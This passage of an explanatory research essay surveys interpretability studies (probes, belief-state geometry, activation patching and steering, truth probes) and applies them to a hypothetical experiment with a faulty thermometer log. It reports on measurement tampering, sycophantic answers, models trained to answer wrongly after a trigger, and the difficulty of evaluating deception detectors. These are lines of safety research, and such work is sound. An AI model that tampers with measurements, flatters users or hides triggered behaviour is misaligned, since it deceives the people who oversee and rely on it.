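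Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that learned the normal pattern of the probes' outputs across all layers on Alice's easy questions, and flagged unusual patterns. The best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. Such a detector would be less useful in the valley, where the station's name already shows which pages are A's.

The main results don't seem to depend on the type of network. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) repeated the experiment with Mamba and a comparable transformer. Transformers are the standard design for language models, while Mamba is a recurrent network that compresses what it has read into a state of fixed size. Probes trained on Alice's easy questions again scored above 0.7 on Bob's hard ones.

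### The truth was in the training data

These results have a serious limit as evidence about planted recording errors. Fine-tuning taught the models the correct answers directly, under Alice's name, alongside Bob's errors, and many of the models had probably learned simple addition and the locations of large cities before fine-tuning. The models never had to infer the truth from faulty records. In the valley, no document about A gives the air temperature, so a model has to work out the offset from the ice before there is anything for a probe to find.

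Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, come closer to this situation because they trained their models to predict measurements, not the outcomes behind them. In one of their four datasets, each text is a short computer program in which a robber and a protector act on a vault containing a diamond, much like the SmartVault. Three measurements indicate whether the diamond is in the vault, but some programs tamper with all three so that it seems to be there when it is gone. Roger and colleagues trained probes on simple programs without tampering, just as an experimenter would train on B's pages, and tested whether the probes could separate real diamonds from fake ones. On most datasets, some more elaborate methods beat the simple baselines but did worse than a model trained on the true outcomes. On a dataset of invented business plans, some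 probes trained on the trusted cases did clearly worse than chance, ranking fake successes above real ones. Transfer from an accurate recorder to a faulty one can therefore fail badly, even when the model predicts the measurements well.

### Hidden states learned from outputs alone

There is better evidence that a model can represent something it has never seen directly, though from a much simpler setting. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from a *hidden Markov model*, a random process that is always in one of several hidden states. At each step, the process emits a symbol and may move to another state, with fixed probabilities. The transformers see only the symbols.

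An observer who knows how the process works but can't see its state can still hold a *belief*, a probability for each hidden state. After each symbol *x*, the observer updates the probability of being in state *j*:

new P(j) = Σ old P(i) × P(x, j | i) / P(x), summed over all states *i*.

Here P(x, j | i) is the probability that the process emits *x* and moves to state *j* when it is in state *i*, and P(x) is the total over all *j*. The first experiment had three hidden states and three symbols. Plotting every belief the observer could reach gives a fractal inside a triangle.

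Shai and colleagues used linear regression to predict these beliefs from the model's 64 activations at its final layer, and the estimates formed the same fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the regression on only 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the estimates collapsed to the middle of the triangle, so the fractal wasn't an artifact of the regression.

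The second experiment shows that a model can keep information it doesn't need yet. The process emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the first two match. The observer can reach 36 beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol and differ only in what they predict later. The model still represented these beliefs differently, although Shai and colleagues had to combine the activations of all its layers to see this clearly. Distances between the model's representations closely matched distances between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched differences in the next prediction much less well (R² = 0.31).

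So training on outputs alone can produce a representation of the state that generated them. But the theory behind this result is about optimal prediction, which requires a model to keep a distinction only if it changes some later prediction. Shai and colleagues didn't test the valley case, but the theory suggests that a model will represent the event only as far as the event helps to predict the text.

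If A's log were the whole corpus, representing the air temperature as well as the logged number wouldn't help a model predict the text. If the corpus also includes the pond, the model has to predict from A's entry whether there was ice, but it doesn't need the temperature in degrees to do that. It could represent the logged number and, separately, whether the day was cold enough for ice. A probe for ice would then succeed on A's pages, but a probe for the temperature in degrees would return the number A logged. Adding consequences with different thresholds, such as the flower, would make the exact temperature more useful. The documents about the memorable days mention nothing that depends on the weather, so even if a probe fails to find −5 °C when the model reads about the barn fire, the model might still be able to work it out when asked.

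### Poker hands with hidden cards

Poker is closer to the valley because some of the facts that matter stay hidden. Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, trained a model based on GPT-2 on more than two million computer-generated hands of Texas Hold'em. They first probed for the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair or three of a kind. A linear probe was right about 80% of the time and a small neural network about 98%. They then hid every other player's cards and probed for the player's chance of winning, which was not a label in the model's training. The estimates had a correlation of 0.59 with chances calculated by simulation, so they accounted for about a third of the variation.

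Kamel and colleagues conclude that the model developed its own representation of the game. Their evidence is weaker than Shai and colleagues' because the rank of a hand follows from cards that are in the text. A neural network probe could work out the rank from activations that encode only the cards. Both kinds of information were also strongest in the early layers, where one would expect activations to stay close to the input. Probing an untrained model of the same design would help show how much the probe computes by itself.

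The same danger applies to the valley. A neural network probe can learn more complicated rules than a linear one, so a good score from it is weaker evidence about the model. For a temperature, it makes sense to start with a linear probe and treat any improvement from a more complex one with caution.

### Two versions of the same biography

A model might store two separate facts about the barn fire, −2 °C for the log and −5 °C for the weather, instead of learning an offset. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, studied a similar conflict. They invented 2,000 people and, for 1,000 of them, wrote two biographies that differed in only one detail, such as the person's university. They trained four language models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on the biographies and examined what happened when a model had to name the university.

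One method Pham and colleagues used, the *logit lens*, converts the activations at each layer into a prediction of the next word, as if the model stopped there. They compared models trained on the conflicting biographies with models trained on only one biography per person. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, both versions' predictions grew steadily more certain until about layer 40. After that, predictions kept growing more certain in the version trained without conflicts, but became less certain in the version trained with them, as the rival answer gained probability. The other three models showed the same difference in their late layers.

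They also tried to switch a model's answer from one version to the other by *patching*, or replacing some of its activations with activations from another run. The most useful replacements came from the model trained without the conflicts. Patching about 30 *attention heads*, components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, switched the answer in 68% to 98% of cases, depending on the model. On conflicts about real subjects, the figure was only 35% to 61%.

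Neither biography was true, so the experiment can help explain how models store two versions of a fact, but it can't show whether they would correct one. Pham and colleagues also looked for a single set of heads that handles conflicts in general. Patching the heads that were important in at least half the cases switched the answer much less often, in 5% to 52% of the invented conflicts. The researchers suggest that different parts of the model retrieve each version and that the stronger signal determines the answer, though they don't rule out a shared mechanism. A shared mechanism is more plausible for the valley's errors, which all follow one rule, than for a thousand unrelated conflicts.

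Patching between models could show whether a model stores the air temperature during the fire or calculates it from A's entry. In the run without a planted error, the model is trained on a Harrow Hill reading of −5 °C for that day. The experimenter could find the activations that carry this reading and patch them into the main model, which should then continue the log with −5 °C instead of −2 °C. If the main model now gives the air temperature as −8 °C, it was subtracting three from a stored reading. If it still answers −5 °C, it probably stores the air temperature separately. This works only if the two models store readings similarly enough, which is more likely if both started from the same pretrained model.

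### How far truth probes carry over

An experimenter could use a probe that separates true statements from false ones instead of training a temperature probe, and apply it to "it was −5 °C at the barn fire" and "it was −2 °C at the barn fire". Slocum and colleagues used such probes on their implanted claims. But a probe trained on ordinary facts may not work on statements about a faulty log.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained truth probes on Llama 3.3 70B, each on one of five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these also worked well on the other four. But the probes did little better than chance (AUROC of about 0.55) on two other datasets. In one, the model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In the other, the prompt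 told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and Ying and colleagues labelled true statements as lies because those statements contradicted what the user expected.

However, a probe trained on all of the datasets together did well on every one. A probe trained on one kind of example may therefore miss a general representation of truth even if the model has one, so the earlier failures don't show that it lacks one. If a truth probe classifies "−2 °C" as true for the valley, the model may accept A's reading, or the probe may not work on statements of this kind. The experimenter should train the probe on many kinds of statement, including ones about accurate stations, and check it on days when B's records give the answer.

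Ying and colleagues also found that training a base model into a chat assistant changes how well probes generalize. Probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth detected sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.62 in the chat version. An experimenter using an open model could therefore train and probe both versions.

### Changing the temperature inside the model

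A probe can succeed even if the model never uses what the probe reads, because some of the information in activations is left over from the input or useful only for other tasks. For example, a probe could usually read the taxi's location from the taxi model that Vafa and colleagues tested, yet the model's routes implied an impossible map. To find out whether a model uses its representation of the air temperature, the experimenter has to change the representation and see how this affects the model's answers.

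Suppose that a probe trained on B's pages gives an estimate *p* for the barn fire. The experimenter can replace the activations *a* with

a′ = a + ((1 − p) / (w · w)) × w

and let the model continue from there. This is the smallest change that makes the probe read 1 °C. The experimenter then asks, in separate runs, for A's log entry, the state of the pond, and what B's thermometer would have shown. The model's answers should depend on what the probe had found:

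| What the changed activations carry | A's log | Pond | B's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The air temperature, which the model uses for all three answers | 4 °C | Open | 1 °C |
| The air temperature, with A's entry stored separately | −2 °C | Open | 1 °C |
| The logged number, from which the model subtracts three for station A | 1 °C | Frozen | −2 °C |
| Nothing that the model uses | −2 °C | Frozen | −5 °C |

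The first row would be the best evidence that the model represents the event and derives the record from it. All three answers change, and A's log stays three degrees above B's. In the third row, A's log and B's reading also change and stay three degrees apart, but 1 °C is now A's entry, so the air is at −2 °C and the pond remains frozen. The experimenter therefore has to check the values, not just whether the two temperatures change, and should repeat the test with several target temperatures.

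If the experimenter instead changes the activations that identify the station from A to B and leaves the temperature alone, only the log entry should change, from −2 °C to −5 °C. As a control, a change of the same size in a random direction should have no consistent effect on any of these answers. Answers to questions unrelated to the weather, such as whose barn burned down, should not change.

If the intervention changes nothing, the result is harder to interpret. Mallen and colleagues tried a similar intervention, reflecting the activations so that a probe would give the opposite answer. Directions calculated from the average difference between true and false statements affected the models' answers much more than those found by logistic regression, a standard method for training such probes. Yet the effects were fairly small in the middle layers, where the average-difference probes generalized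 best. Changing early layers produced more or less random answers, probably because the altered activations were unlike anything the models normally compute.

Ying and colleagues found an even clearer separation between what a probe can read from a model and what the model uses. In a model with 8 billion parameters, they shifted the activations along different truth directions and measured how much more probable the right answer to a factual question was than a wrong one. Shifting along most of the directions specific to one kind of truth increased this margin slightly, while shifting along the general direction reduced it slightly, even though a probe could use such a direction to recognize truth in every dataset. They suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, and that the model uses only the specific ones. A probe trained on B's pages could likewise find a direction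 that tracks the air temperature but that the model does not use when it answers.

The model may also store the same information in several places, so changing one copy has no effect. On the test days, A's entry is in the prompt, and the model can read it again in a later layer. The memorable days are better for this test because their prompts contain no readings, though the model may still recall the entry from its parameters after the change. The experimenter should try other layers, change several at once, and patch in complete activations from another day before concluding that the model doesn't use the air temperature.

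### Whether the model believes its own record

Even a successful intervention doesn't settle what the model believes. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers can't yet test lie detectors for AI properly because they lack examples in which they can be confident that a model is deceiving someone. Labeling an answer as deceptive requires knowing what the model believes and intends, and its behavior often fits several explanations. Fine-tuning doesn't remove the problem, since a fine-tuned model's beliefs are about as hard to establish as an ordinary model's.

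One of their examples is a model trained to give wrong answers after a trigger. The model might "know" that the answers are false, or training might have led it to treat the trigger as changing which answer is right. Bob's name could work either way. Prompts can have similar effects. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini model that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make the model drop the claim, and they think the prompt had really changed its beliefs about its identity. The model usually gave up less plausible roles as soon as they told it to stop.

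The valley experiment avoids part of this difficulty. The experimenter wrote down each day's air temperature before training, so the labels for the probe don't depend on what the model believes. The experimenter also doesn't have to decide whether a model that writes −2 °C in A's log intends to mislead anyone, because −2 °C is the correct continuation.

But the ambiguity about the trigger remains. A model that computes A's entries by adding three to the air temperature may represent the thermometer as faulty, or it may treat "°C" in A's log as a separate scale, like kelvin, on which −5 is correctly written as −2. Both models would contain the same offset and respond the same way to every change in the table. Asking whether Harrow Hill's thermometer is accurate might distinguish them, provided the model can put what it has learned into words.
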